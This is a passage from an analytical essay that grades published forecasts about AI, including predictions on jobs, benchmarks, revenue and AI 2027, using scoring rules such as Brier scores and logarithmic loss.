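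Radiologists would also be going outside their expertise if they forecast how good neural networks will become. Although they knew better than Hinton what their job involved, he was better placed to judge how much of it AI could eventually do.

### Entry-level office jobs and the missing comparison

Counting radiologists is enough to refute the claim that hospitals would hardly need any, but it doesn't show how AI affected their number. If the number rose by 10% but would have risen by 15% without AI, then AI reduced it. If it would have risen by only 5%, AI increased it. Evaluating a claim about AI's effect therefore requires an estimate of what would have happened without it.

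The problem is more serious for a prediction whose deadline hasn't arrived. In May 2025 Amodei told the news site Axios that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years, or by May 2030 at the latest. As with his forecast about code, "could" leaves the probability unstated. He also didn't say whether he meant half of the jobs that existed in 2025 or half of those that would exist in 2030 without AI.

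Gans takes some comfort from the radiologists, comparing them to a canary in a coal mine whose survival shows that the air is safe. But if licensing and insurance protected radiologists, their continued employment is weak evidence that office workers without such protection are safe. Economists at Stanford have used the same image for young workers, but their findings are less reassuring.

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, use records from the payroll company ADP that cover 3.5 to 5 million employees a month. They rank occupations by exposure, an estimate of how many of an occupation's tasks language models could take over, and divide them into fifths. Total employment rose by about 6% between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, so they see no general loss of jobs. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by 11% in the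 two most exposed fifths and grew by 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in the more exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the less exposed ones (0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81). Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Employers mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them.

The 19% shortfall is based on the assumption that, without AI, exposed jobs would have grown as fast as less exposed ones. Of every 100 workers aged 22 to 25 in November 2022, about 57 had exposed jobs and 43 had less exposed jobs. By June 2026, there were about 51 in exposed jobs and 47 in less exposed ones. If the exposed jobs had also grown by 10%, there would have been 63 of them. But if AI pushed young people out of exposed jobs and into other work, some of the growth from 43 to 47 is an effect of AI, and the benchmark of 63 is too high. If this effect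 explains all of that growth, the shortfall is 11%.

Both figures are well below half. By the same measure, the gap was 15% in July 2025, so it widened by about 4 percentage points in 11 months. At that rate, it would reach about 36% by May 2030. Amodei's prediction therefore requires the gap to widen faster, even if AI caused all of it. That could happen, because AI systems are improving quickly and firms may adopt them faster.

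### Remote work as a rival explanation

The jobs most exposed to AI are largely those that people can do from home. Software developers rank near the top for both AI exposure and remote work, and electricians near the bottom. In *The Broken Ladder*, Lambert and Schindler (2026) studied 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in four countries. They compared occupations two standard deviations apart on each measure. Examined separately, each measure predicted a fall of about 5 percentage points in the junior share of new hires by 2025. When they included both at once, the effect of remote work remained, but that of AI shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero. They suggest that remote work makes juniors harder to supervise and teach. This is supported by their finding that firms that had advertised remote jobs in 2021 and 2022 later hired relatively fewer juniors.

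The timing also suggests that AI was not the original cause. The economist David Deming notes in Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* that the relative decline in junior hiring began in early 2022, months before ChatGPT. According to OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026), an analysis by the New York Fed also linked graduates' unemployment to remote work rather than AI.

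Brynjolfsson and colleagues accept that the exposed jobs were already declining relative to other jobs. Those jobs had boomed during the pandemic, and by November 2022 they were back at about their earlier relative position. The decline then continued for more than three years, which a return to normal wouldn't explain. Adjusting for Lambert and Schindler's measure of remote work narrows the gap between the most and least exposed fifths only from 18 percentage points to 15. The researchers also find slower growth in exposed jobs that people can't do from home, such as bank teller and receptionist. This is their best evidence against remote work as the whole explanation, although employers had been automating clerical work with older software for decades.

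Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation weakens their result more, halving it from 18 points to 9. That could mean AI replaces the textbook knowledge graduates bring, or that something else has harmed their prospects. Conversable Economist's *The Job Market for Recent College Graduates* (2026) mentions lost learning during the pandemic as one possibility. The payroll data may also be unrepresentative. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap was 13.2 points in ADP's records but only 2.2 in a large national survey, with an interval that includes zero.

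Evidence on graduates is mixed in another way. *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025) finds that unemployment among graduates in more exposed occupations rose by 0.55 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.20. Yet the number of graduates employed in these occupations also rose, and the decline in employment was among young workers without a degree. The survey behind these figures classifies unemployed people by the occupation of their last job, so it can't assign an occupation to new graduates who have never had a job. Brynjolfsson and colleagues likewise find a clear gap in occupations with few graduates. Judging Amodei's prediction by graduates alone could therefore miss many of the jobs it covers.

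### Data that would resolve the prediction

Part of the prediction can be shown to be wrong without estimating what would have happened without AI. If official unemployment never reaches 10% by May 2030, Amodei's figure was too high, regardless of AI's effect. To test the claim about jobs, someone should choose a list of white-collar occupations now, define entry-level (for example, as the first three years of a career), and compare government counts for May 2025 and May 2030. The monthly figures in Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators June 2026 Update* (2026), which track employment by age and exposure to AI, can show well before then whether the gap is still widening.

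If the count does halve, or unemployment reaches 10%, people will still have to work out the cause, since a recession could do the same. Researchers would need records from individual firms showing when they adopted AI, how much they use it, how many staff work remotely and whom they hire. They could then compare four groups of firms. In an invented example, juniors make up 40% of new hires at firms with neither AI nor remote work, 38% with AI only, 35% with remote work only, and 30% with both. At firms with both, removing AI would raise the share by 5 points and removing remote work would raise it by 8, although the total fall is only 10. Because the effects overlap, there is no single percentage of the fall that can be attributed to AI. Deming thinks remote work split junior jobs into routine digital tasks that AI can take over, which would make such an overlap plausible.

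Firms that adopt AI also differ from those that don't, and some may stop hiring juniors because they expect AI to improve. A software company could compare firms more fairly by giving them access to a new AI agent in random order, then tracking their hiring by age. This comparison would still miss any jobs lost at firms without the agent because competitors used it to take their customers.

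## Forecasters scored on the same questions

Hinton and Amodei each chose his own question, so a bad result may reflect a hard question as much as poor judgement. It is fairer to compare people who answer the same questions under rules fixed in advance. Several surveys and contests about AI have worked this way since 2021, and enough of their deadlines have passed to compare AI researchers with people who forecast all kinds of events.

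### Two scores that reward honesty

Suppose a forecaster gives an event the probability q, and let o equal 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't. The Brier score is the average over all questions of

(q − o)².

The logarithmic loss is the average of

−ln(the probability the forecaster gave to what happened).

Lower is better for both the Brier score and log loss. Someone who answers 50% every time gets a Brier score of 0.25 and a log loss of 0.693 whatever happens, so a forecaster with any skill should score lower. Greenblatt's bits for Amodei's forecast about code measure the same log loss with logarithms to base 2.

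Some reasonable-looking scores reward exaggeration. Suppose a forecaster believes an event has a 70% chance, and the organisers penalise her by the distance between her forecast q and the outcome o. Her expected penalty is 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42 if she says 70%, but only 0.30 if she says 100%. Under the Brier score, her expected penalty is 0.21 if she says 70% and 0.30 if she says 100%, so she does better by saying what she believes.

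This holds for any belief p. In the formula given earlier for the expected Brier score, p(1 − p) + (p − q)², only the second term depends on what she says, and it is lowest when q = p. Her expected logarithmic loss is

−p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q),

and its slope as q changes is (q − p) ÷ (q(1 − q)). The slope is negative below p and positive above it, so the loss is again lowest at q = p. A contest that pays only the winner can spoil this, because a forecaster who needs to finish first may gamble on extreme answers.

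Logarithmic loss penalizes confident mistakes more heavily than the Brier score does. If an event doesn't happen, a forecaster who gave it 99% has a Brier score of 0.98, and one who gave it 99.9% has 0.998. Their logarithmic losses are 4.6 and 6.9, and for someone who said 100% the loss is infinite. Logarithmic loss is therefore better when it matters whether a risk is 1 in 100 or 1 in 1,000, but a single confident mistake can dominate a forecaster's overall score.

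A Brier score also mixes two abilities, which Lu (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, calls calibration and resolution. Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and frequencies. Resolution in this sense is the ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones. Forecasters also use the word for settling a question, so "discrimination" is clearer. When half of all the events happen, the score breaks down as

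Brier score = 0.25 + calibration error − discrimination.

In an invented example, three people forecast the same 100 events. Eighty per cent of the first 50 events happen, as do 20% of the other 50.

| Forecast for the first 50 and the other 50 | Calibration error | Discrimination | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 80% and 20% | 0 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| 100% and 0% | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.20 |

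The forecaster who always says 50% is perfectly calibrated, but those forecasts are useless. The forecaster who says 100% and 0% is badly overconfident but scores better because she can tell the two groups of events apart. A reader who knew she was overconfident could correct for it by reading her 100% as 80%.

### Three forecasts about OpenAI's risk levels

AI Digest, a website that explains developments in AI, surveyed 421 people between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025 about what would happen by the end of 2025. Four of the questions, one for each risk area, concerned OpenAI's ratings of its own models' risks as low, medium, high or critical. OpenAI dropped one area, persuasion, before the year ended, so that question had no answer. The other three resolved yes.

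| Level that OpenAI would report | Median forecast | Brier score | Logarithmic loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium or higher for cybersecurity | 60% | 0.1600 | 0.511 |
| High or higher for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 30% | 0.4900 | 1.204 |
| Medium or higher for model autonomy | 65% | 0.1225 | 0.431 |
| Average | | 0.2575 | 0.715 |
| Always 50% | | 0.2500 | 0.693 |

The median forecasts scored slightly worse than a forecast of 50% on every question. This is almost no evidence that the forecasters lacked skill. If the median on the weapons question had been 33% instead of 30%, they would have beaten that forecast on both scores. Even if 60%, 30% and 65% had been exactly the right probabilities and the questions were independent, a forecaster who stated them would score worse than 0.25 about 40% of the time.

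The likelihood ratio supports the same conclusion. Multiplying the three medians gives a probability of 11.7% for three yeses, against 12.5% for three coin tosses. The outcome is therefore only 1.07 times as likely under coin tosses as under the medians.

The questions also weren't independent, because one company graded its own models on one scale in one year, and a better general model tends to raise several risk levels at once. If the levels always rose together or not at all, the three answers would contain no more information than one. A respondent who expected the levels to move together could have given up to 30% to all three rising, even though the product of her separate answers was 11.7%. Scoring each answer separately doesn't measure whether she understood this.

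A further problem is that the answers depended on OpenAI's own reports. The questions, as worded in *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025), asked whether a system would be "reported by OpenAI" at a given level, so respondents had to predict what the models could do, how cautiously OpenAI would read its test results, and whether it would keep the same scale. Some thought the company would avoid reporting a high risk. Epoch AI, which analysed the survey's results, considers this a small part of why the forecast for weapons was too low. It thinks the larger reason was that respondents didn't expect models to give much help to people with only basic training.

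OpenAI then replaced the scale in April 2025 and began to track biological and chemical risks differently. In May, Binksmith and colleagues expected to score the weapons question as ambiguous, but the survey's final results count it as a yes. Without that question, the average Brier score is 0.141 and the logarithmic loss 0.471, both far better than chance. The 421 respondents therefore look skilled or useless depending on whether a grade on OpenAI's new scale counts as a grade on its old one. An independent trial of how much a model helps novices would measure capability better, though it would cost far more than reading a company's report.

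### Benchmarks, revenue and public concern

The survey's other questions asked for numbers. Five of them concerned benchmarks related to AI research.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Best score when the survey opened | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Open-ended machine-learning problems | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Software issues | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
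| Cybench | Cybersecurity competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | Simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | Very hard mathematics problems | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

On RE-Bench, 0 is the score of the code the model starts with and 1 is that of an expert's solution.

These are good forecasts, given how far the scores had to rise, but some of the accuracy is luck. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced its model o3 with a reported 24% on FrontierMath. According to Epoch AI, the median forecast was about 30 points too low among people who answered before the announcement and about 10 points too high among those who answered afterwards. Pooling the two groups produced the almost perfect figure of 40%. The RE-Bench forecasts may also look more accurate than they were, because the result comes from a single model on five of the seven tasks, and other models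 might have scored higher.

Some of the errors were not the respondents' fault. The organisers told them that the best score on Cybench was 35%, unaware that a US government institute had already measured 45%. OSWorld's maintainers changed most of its tasks in July 2025, so the forecast and the result refer to partly different tests. Other errors were avoidable. A few respondents predicted RE-Bench scores above 1.82, although the survey's background material implied that the average could not exceed that.

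The largest miss was on revenue. The median respondent expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined annualised revenue (a month's revenue times twelve) of $16 billion, and they reached $30.4 billion. The survey had given $4.7 billion as the starting point, using a figure for OpenAI from August 2024. Epoch AI puts the true figure at the end of that year at about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied growth by a factor of 3.4, which would have given about $22 billion from the correct starting point. The outdated figure therefore explains less than half of the error, and the rest arose because revenue grew by a factor of about 4.8.

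Respondents overestimated how much public concern about AI would grow. The polling company Gallup regularly asks Americans to name the country's most important problem, and in late 2024 about 0.4% gave an answer about computers or advancing technology. The median forecast for the end of 2025 was 2%, and the result was 0.625%. Epoch AI reports that some of those who expected much more concern had predicted that AI would disrupt jobs and that worries about its safety would spread. Because the same respondents also underestimated AI's commercial success, their errors are hard to describe as general optimism or pessimism about AI.

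Some respondents also gave ranges that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. If they were well calibrated, about 80% of those ranges should have contained it. The share that did was 87% for SWE-bench Verified and 58% for revenue, and it averaged about 77% over the seven numerical questions. That average is close to 80%, but it rests on only seven outcomes. The 111 revenue ranges were all scored against the same surprising result, so they are closer to one test of calibration than to 111.

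### Short and long timelines

Most respondents heard of the survey through AI Digest's newsletter or X posts, and they were not typical even of people who work on AI. About 73% said they had some professional or academic experience in the field, usually five years or less. Half expected that by 2030 there would be "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that it would lead to something extremely bad, such as human extinction.

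People who expected such machines by 2030 also predicted higher benchmark scores, but their predictions were no more accurate. Their accuracy scores averaged −0.014 across the five benchmarks, compared with 0.059 for people who gave later dates. Higher is better, and individual accuracy scores ranged from about −6 to 2. If the two groups were equally good, a gap at least this large would arise about 39% of the time.

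The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* notes that respondents got the benchmarks about right and had a median date of 2030 for machines that surpass people, which would "naively" suggest that AI is on track for 2030. That inference is weak because respondents with later dates did just as well. Someone can expect benchmark scores to rise quickly and still think AI is far from replacing workers, because benchmarks leave out so much of the work. Epoch AI gives the example of Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize, who has argued that machines that surpass people are decades away. He disagrees with short-timeline forecasters mainly about what benchmarks mean, which a contest to predict benchmark scores can't settle.

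The project's own staff, who are known for short timelines, did well. Three of those who agreed to be named placed 10th, 16th and 41st out of 413 forecasters. But these results come only from people who chose to share them, and one colleague stayed anonymous because he was in charge of scoring. All three overestimated progress on at least one benchmark.

### Researchers against skilled generalists

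Machine-learning researchers know how models work, while generalist forecasters have practised turning evidence into probabilities. In an early test of the generalists, Jacob Steinhardt's research group at Berkeley asked forecasters on Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accuracy, to predict the best scores on four benchmarks. The forecasts were made in August 2021 and covered June of each of the next four years. *AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt, 2022) compares the first predictions with the results. On MATH, a set of problems from school mathematics competitions, the forecasters expected the best score to rise from 6.9% to 12.7%, but it rose to 50.3%. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in many subjects, they expected 57.1% and the result was about 68%. Both results were far outside the range the forecasters had thought likely.

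A model called Minerva scored the 50.3% on MATH, and its developers published the result on the day of the deadline. Had the deadline been one day earlier, the best score would have been about 7%, and the same forecast would have been too high. Hypermind's software also limited how wide a range forecasters could enter, which may explain some of their apparent overconfidence.

Steinhardt guessed that the typical machine-learning researcher would have done even worse. He himself had found the MATH forecasts surprisingly bold, and at least one person had told his group that the benchmark was pointless because it was so far beyond the models. But researchers hadn't registered any forecasts, so his only evidence was remarks.

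A year later Steinhardt reached nearly the opposite view. *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) ranks five forecasts of MATH and MMLU scores. He and the crowd on the forecasting site Metaculus were about equal at the top, followed by AI experts from a separate tournament, that tournament's superforecasters (generalists with a strong record) and, last, Hypermind. The ranking rests on two benchmarks, and because the tournament had asked only about 2024 and 2030, Steinhardt had to judge its participants by what Metaculus then expected for 2024 rather than by actual results.

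He suggests that the researchers did better because those who volunteer a forecast may be better informed, and because people think harder about a formal prediction with a little money at stake than about a casual remark. Researchers may also hear news sooner. In the tournament's first round, the top of the superforecasters' range for MATH in 2024 was 55%, apparently because they hadn't heard about Minerva. One person who took part in both contests wrote that they had skipped the MMLU question because they had known GPT-4's score for months.

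The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make forecasts more accurate, held the tournament in 2022. It asked 169 domain experts and superforecasters to make predictions about threats to humanity, including AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the results for the 38 of 172 questions that had been settled by mid-2025. Both groups had given low probabilities to what AI went on to achieve. QuALITY, in the table, is a benchmark of questions about long texts.

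| What AI achieved | Probability from domain experts | Probability from superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| The score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| The score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| The score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The experts gave each of the four outcomes 2.2 to 3.7 times the probability that the superforecasters did. Because all four depended on how fast language models improved, the combined ratio is probably much closer to 3 than to 65, which is roughly what multiplying the ratios would give if the outcomes were independent. A ratio of 65 would be strong evidence that the experts understood AI better.

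The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups were almost equally accurate across all 38 questions. The most and least accurate groups were 0.18 standard deviations apart, and the difference was not statistically significant. The institute's summary includes no separate test of the AI questions, so the experts' lead on them is suggestive at best. Both groups did far better than educated members of the public, but neither group's individual forecasts were more accurate than two simple formulas, one predicting no change and the other predicting that the current trend would continue.

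Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, over five times the gap between the best and worst groups. A reader with many forecasts would therefore gain more by combining them than by choosing which group to trust. But the median didn't clearly beat the formula that extrapolated the trend.

The Forecasting Research Institute also surveys computer scientists, economists, technologists and the public every month about what they expect from AI, as *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes. In November and December 2025, the median expert predicted that the best score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after that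 round of the survey closed.

The forecasters were wrong, but by less than "five years early" suggests. A commenter on the institute's article pointed out that the test had 15 problems, so a score of 33% means five solved. The four best earlier models had each solved at least one and together had solved three, so GPT-5.2 added two problems to what AI could already do. The experts and superforecasters gave similar answers to most of the panel's questions. Where they differed, the experts tended to expect more progress, as they had in the 2022 tournament.

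In its fifth wave, published in February 2026, the panel was asked when AI would beat superforecasters on ForecastBench, a benchmark of questions about future events. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) argues that the institute's summary made superforecasters sound more bullish about AI's chances than the full report did. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has a commercial interest in the answer. In 2025, Lu found that the best language models seemed to beat a human crowd on 464 questions but were still significantly worse than expert forecasters.

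In July 2026 the institute claimed that AI had matched superforecasters on ForecastBench. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, disputes the part of this claim that rests on questions taken from prediction markets. Each entrant receives the current market price for these questions. By 11 August, 442 entrants had done worse than that price, and none had beaten it after Dominus corrected for the 527 tests involved. Without this correction, a 5% false-alarm rate would make about 26 of 527 unskilled forecasters look skilled. An AI system and a superforecaster who both stay close to the price will get similar scores, so a tie on these questions is weak evidence that they forecast equally well.

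This record of scored forecasts is small. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND review drafted largely by language models, lists the shortage of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. The longer-range forecasts that attract most attention therefore have little scored evidence behind them. The short-run results of the 2022 tournament don't show whose long-range forecasts to trust, because participants' accuracy on those questions had almost no correlation with how much risk they saw by 2100. The RAND review also notes that rewording a survey question can move researchers' median date for human-level machines by ten to fifteen years.

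### Predicting which research idea will work

Researchers might be better at predicting single experiments in their own field than benchmark scores, which depend on what hundreds of people at many companies do. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, tested this by showing researchers two ideas for the same goal, such as two ways to get round a model's safety training, and asking which had performed better on a set of benchmarks. The answers came from published papers, and the team discarded the few judgements by people who had already read about both ideas.

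Twenty-five specialists in language processing, five for each of five topics, spent about nine minutes on each pair. The majority vote of the five was right for 22 of the 45 pairs (48.9%), which is about chance. Each specialist agreed with the majority about 75% of the time, so they weren't answering at random. They shared ideas about what makes a method promising, but those ideas didn't help them pick the winner.

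With only 45 pairs, the result is compatible with a true success rate from about 35% to 63%, so the researchers may have had some skill. Wen and colleagues also call the sample challenging, and the researchers might have done better on easier comparisons. For each topic, the team then picked the most accurate of the five researchers, which raised the success rate to 60.0%. This is no evidence of skill, because the team chose these people after seeing their results. If five people guess on nine pairs by tossing coins, the most accurate will be right about 69% of the time on average.

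A language model that the team had trained on 6,000 earlier comparisons got 64.4% of the same pairs right. It beat the majority vote by seven pairs, which is too few to be sure of a real difference. It also got 77% right on the full test of 1,585 pairs, which is much firmer evidence that the outcomes can be predicted to some extent. Untrained models did no better than chance on the full test, even with access to earlier papers. Feedback on thousands of cases seems to have helped the trained model, and such feedback is also one of Kahneman and Klein's conditions for trusting a person's intuition.

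### Forecasts that ran high

Experts underestimated AI on MATH, the olympiad and LiveCodeBench Pro, but they have overestimated it elsewhere, so the record doesn't support pushing every forecast upwards. Respondents to the AI Digest survey overestimated progress on SWE-bench Verified, and so did the scenario *AI 2027*. It predicted a score of 85% by mid-2025, when the best was 74.5%, according to the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. In Steinhardt's contest, progress was slower than forecast on a test of whether image-recognition models can resist deliberate attempts to fool them. The survey's forecast of public concern was more than three times too high, and the economists and machine-learning experts who forecast METR's 2025 trial expected a large speed-up where METR measured a slowdown.

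Forecasters can also overcorrect. After o3's surprising result on FrontierMath, survey respondents raised their forecasts above the eventual score. The writer of Epoch AI's analysis admits expecting a score well over 50% that May, partly because of o3's result.

Another possible explanation for the experts' lead on AI is that specialists tend to expect fast progress in their own field, whether or not it comes. That would have helped them on AI benchmarks, and it would also fit the 2022 tournament's climate results, where experts and superforecasters were both too optimistic and the experts were further off. The experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. The experts expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air a year and the superforecasters expected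 0.32 million, but the result was 0.01 million.

How often forecasts are too low also depends on which questions the organisers ask. Researchers usually build a benchmark when models are bad at it, so a score that starts at 7% can surprise people far more by rising than by falling. The reverse is true near the top of the scale, where a forecast of 88% can't be more than 12 points too low. Suppose, with invented numbers, that forecasters are too low on 80% of questions about benchmarks and 20% of questions about AI's effects on society. In a contest with 30 benchmark questions and 10 about society, they will be too low 65% of the time. If the contest has 10 benchmark questions and 30 about society, the same people will be too low 35% of the time and will seem to exaggerate.

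The order in which questions are settled creates a further bias. When a question asks what year something will happen, early success settles it, while slow progress leaves it open. The olympiad question counted in the 2025 results only because AI had reached the gold-medal standard. If AI had fallen short, nobody could yet have scored the forecasters who expected a quick win.

One of the tournament's questions is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists. The experts gave this a 9% chance and the superforecasters 1%. If he does, the result will favour the experts by a factor of 9. If he doesn't, it will favour the superforecasters by a factor of only 0.99 ÷ 0.91, or about 1.09, so they would need about 26 such results to offset one miss.

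## Published predictions graded afterwards

The contests above set their questions and scoring rules before anyone answered. Most predictions about AI appear instead in essays, annual reports and posts. Somebody has to decide later what counts as success, and that decision can affect the grade as much as the events do.

### AI 2027 as a timetable

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) describe step by step how AI could take over AI research during 2027 and soon far surpass people. They found most claims about the future too vague, so they wrote one detailed scenario with dates and numbers.

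Daniel Kokotajlo already had a reputation as a forecaster. In 2021 he wrote a scenario for the years up to 2026, and Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says that "he got it all right" before listing exceptions. The scenario had the United States restricting chip exports to China in mid-2024 and AI beating people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but both happened in late 2022. It also predicted a rise in AI propaganda that didn't happen. The writer had helped with *AI 2027*, and so was grading a colleague. There is also a selection effect, because a failed 2021 scenario would probably have attracted much less attention four years later.

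In February 2026 the AI Futures Project, which Kokotajlo founded, graded the part of *AI 2027* that covered 2025. It gave each quantity a pace relative to the scenario. In its simplest form,

pace = time the scenario took to reach a level ÷ time the world took to reach it.

A pace of 1 means that the world is on schedule, and 0.5 means that it is moving half as fast. For example, OpenAI was valued at $300 billion when the scenario appeared on 3 April 2025. In the scenario, the leading company was worth $500 billion by June, and OpenAI reached that value in October. Counting to the middle of each month, the predicted time was 73 days and the actual time was 195, which gives a pace of 0.37. Other days in those months would give anything from 0.28 to 0.49.

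The project put the overall pace at about 65%. It averaged the predictions within categories such as compute and revenue, and then averaged across the categories, which gave between 58% and 66% depending on the kind of average. The 15 individual predictions have a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The project prefers the lower figure because seven of the 15 concern compute, which grew mostly on schedule. That is a good reason, but someone who hears only "65%" won't know that another sensible average was 84%.

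By July 2026 the project thought the pace was "more like 75%", and in August its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gave a range of 70–90%. Neither figure comes from regrading the same list of predictions. For the August grading, the project removed the benchmark predictions for mid-2025 and the compute predictions for late 2025. It also left out a prediction about a Chinese company's compute for lack of data, and split one estimate of AI's effect on research into two. Removing old predictions makes sense for measuring the current pace, but it also removed a clear miss, since the best score on SWE-bench Verified had risen by only 2.5 of the predicted 13 percentage points by mid-2025. The compute predictions had mostly done well, so it is unclear whether the changes to the list raised or lowered the result.

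The largest miss was on public attention to AI, which showed no rise in the survey the authors had chosen. They wondered whether they had picked the wrong measure, because AI seemed far more prominent to them than a year before. A commenter replied that the authors mostly hear from people who are already interested in AI. One of the authors agreed that a reader with no other information should trust the survey over the authors' impressions. The same author relayed a suggestion to drop the category, since public attention doesn't make AI improve faster. Dropping it is reasonable if the aim is to predict AI's progress, but public attention should still count in judging how well the scenario foresaw the world.

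The project uses the pace to shift the scenario's later dates. In the scenario, AI goes from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027, between 21 and 33 months after publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace, this would happen between 32 and 51 months after publication, from late 2027 to mid-2029. At 90%, it would happen from March 2027 to April 2028. In February the project expected compute and staff to grow more slowly than before, and adjusting for this gave a period from mid-2028 to mid-2030.

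### The regrading after METR's report

METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had doubled changed the grade again. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that AI now multiplies the pace of progress by about 1.7, which is five months ahead of the scenario.

The authors regraded only one quantity, which had been among the scenario's worst-scoring predictions. In February they had judged that AI sped up research at the end of 2025 about as much as they had originally assumed it did in early 2025. Most of that gap arose because they had lowered their estimate for early 2025, so a corrected assumption showed up in the grades as slow progress.

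The 1.7 is also uncertain. METR wouldn't have been surprised by a total acceleration of 1.3 or 3. If AI caused 80% of the increase in each case, the pace without its help would have been 1.06 or 1.4, so AI would have multiplied the pace by 1.2 (1.3 ÷ 1.06) or 2.1 (3 ÷ 1.4). At the low figure, the world could easily be behind the scenario.

The authors now all expect that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development. By this they mean roughly AI so good that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than do without it. According to Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, Eli Lifland's median had been about 2030, and Kokotajlo had given an acceleration like this one a probability of about 4%. If METR is right, the 4% forecast has a Brier score of 0.92, close to the worst possible. The same event would support the 2025 scenario,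 so someone who credits Kokotajlo, its lead author, for the scenario should also count his later 4% forecast against him.

Zvi thinks the change goes in the right direction but too far, and puts the chance of such a researcher in 2027 somewhat under 50%. He also asks why people needed METR's report when the companies had been describing the same acceleration for months.

### What an average pace hides

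An average pace above 1 doesn't mean that a scenario's milestones will arrive early. If one quantity moves at twice the predicted pace and another at half, the average is 1.25, but a milestone that needs both and was predicted to take 24 months will take 48. In the February grading, OpenAI's revenue had slightly exceeded the prediction ($20 billion a year instead of $18 billion), while its valuation was far below the prediction. Neither figure is much evidence of whether AI can do research, which the rest of the scenario depends on.

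The measured pace can also depend on which predicted trajectory is used for comparison. METR's 80% time horizon for coding grew at 1.04 times the pace of one trajectory from the authors' 2025 model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the trajectory they originally published, in a graph that contained an error. Readers in 2025 saw only that graph, so 0.66 is the fairer grade for what the authors told the public, while 1.04 is more useful for deciding whether to trust the corrected model.

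Naam raises a more serious problem. He estimates that AI completes real research tasks with 80% reliability only if they take a person no more than about nine minutes at Google or 16 at OpenAI, and that the scenario overestimates the length of the research tasks AI can complete more than a hundredfold. The scenario used METR's kind of task, with a warning that real work might differ, so the forecast did not clearly fail. But AI has to do real research to speed up its own development, so a forecast can be right about benchmarks and still be badly wrong about when that speed-up happens.

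The predictions for 2025 were also easier to make, since they mostly extended existing trends. The authors admit that one passage, about companies training models to follow a written specification, was already true when they published it. The predictions for 2027 depend on how much AI speeds up AI research, and good grades for 2025 are weak evidence about that.

Finally, a pace doesn't measure how confident the authors were. They explained in November 2025 that 2027 had been their single most likely year but that their medians were somewhat later. For example, a forecaster might give 20% to 2027, 15% each to 2028 and 2029, and smaller amounts to each later year. She would think that 2027 is the most likely year but also that AI will probably arrive after it, and a scenario set in 2027 would show only the first belief.

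### The State of AI Report's hits and misses

The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review of the field, ends with about ten predictions for the next twelve months. A year later its authors grade each one as a hit, a partial hit or a miss. For the 69 predictions they made from 2018 to 2025, they count 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses, which is a hit rate of 48%, or 57% if each partial hit counts as half a hit.

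Whether 48% is a good result depends on how likely the events were. If well-informed outsiders would have given the events an average probability of 25%, they would have expected about 17 hits, and 33 would be very strong evidence of skill (more than four standard deviations above 17, if the events were independent). If the average was 60%, they would have expected about 41 hits, and 33 would be a poor result.

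The authors say that a coin flip is the wrong comparison because most of their predictions concern unlikely events. Some do, such as the prediction that AI companies that discover drugs would succeed in 2021. Others predicted that little would change, and a hit rate counts correct predictions of both kinds equally. For example, they correctly predicted that no self-driving company would drive more than 15 million miles in 2019, when the highest figure they list is 1.45 million, and that challengers would fail to dent Nvidia's market position.

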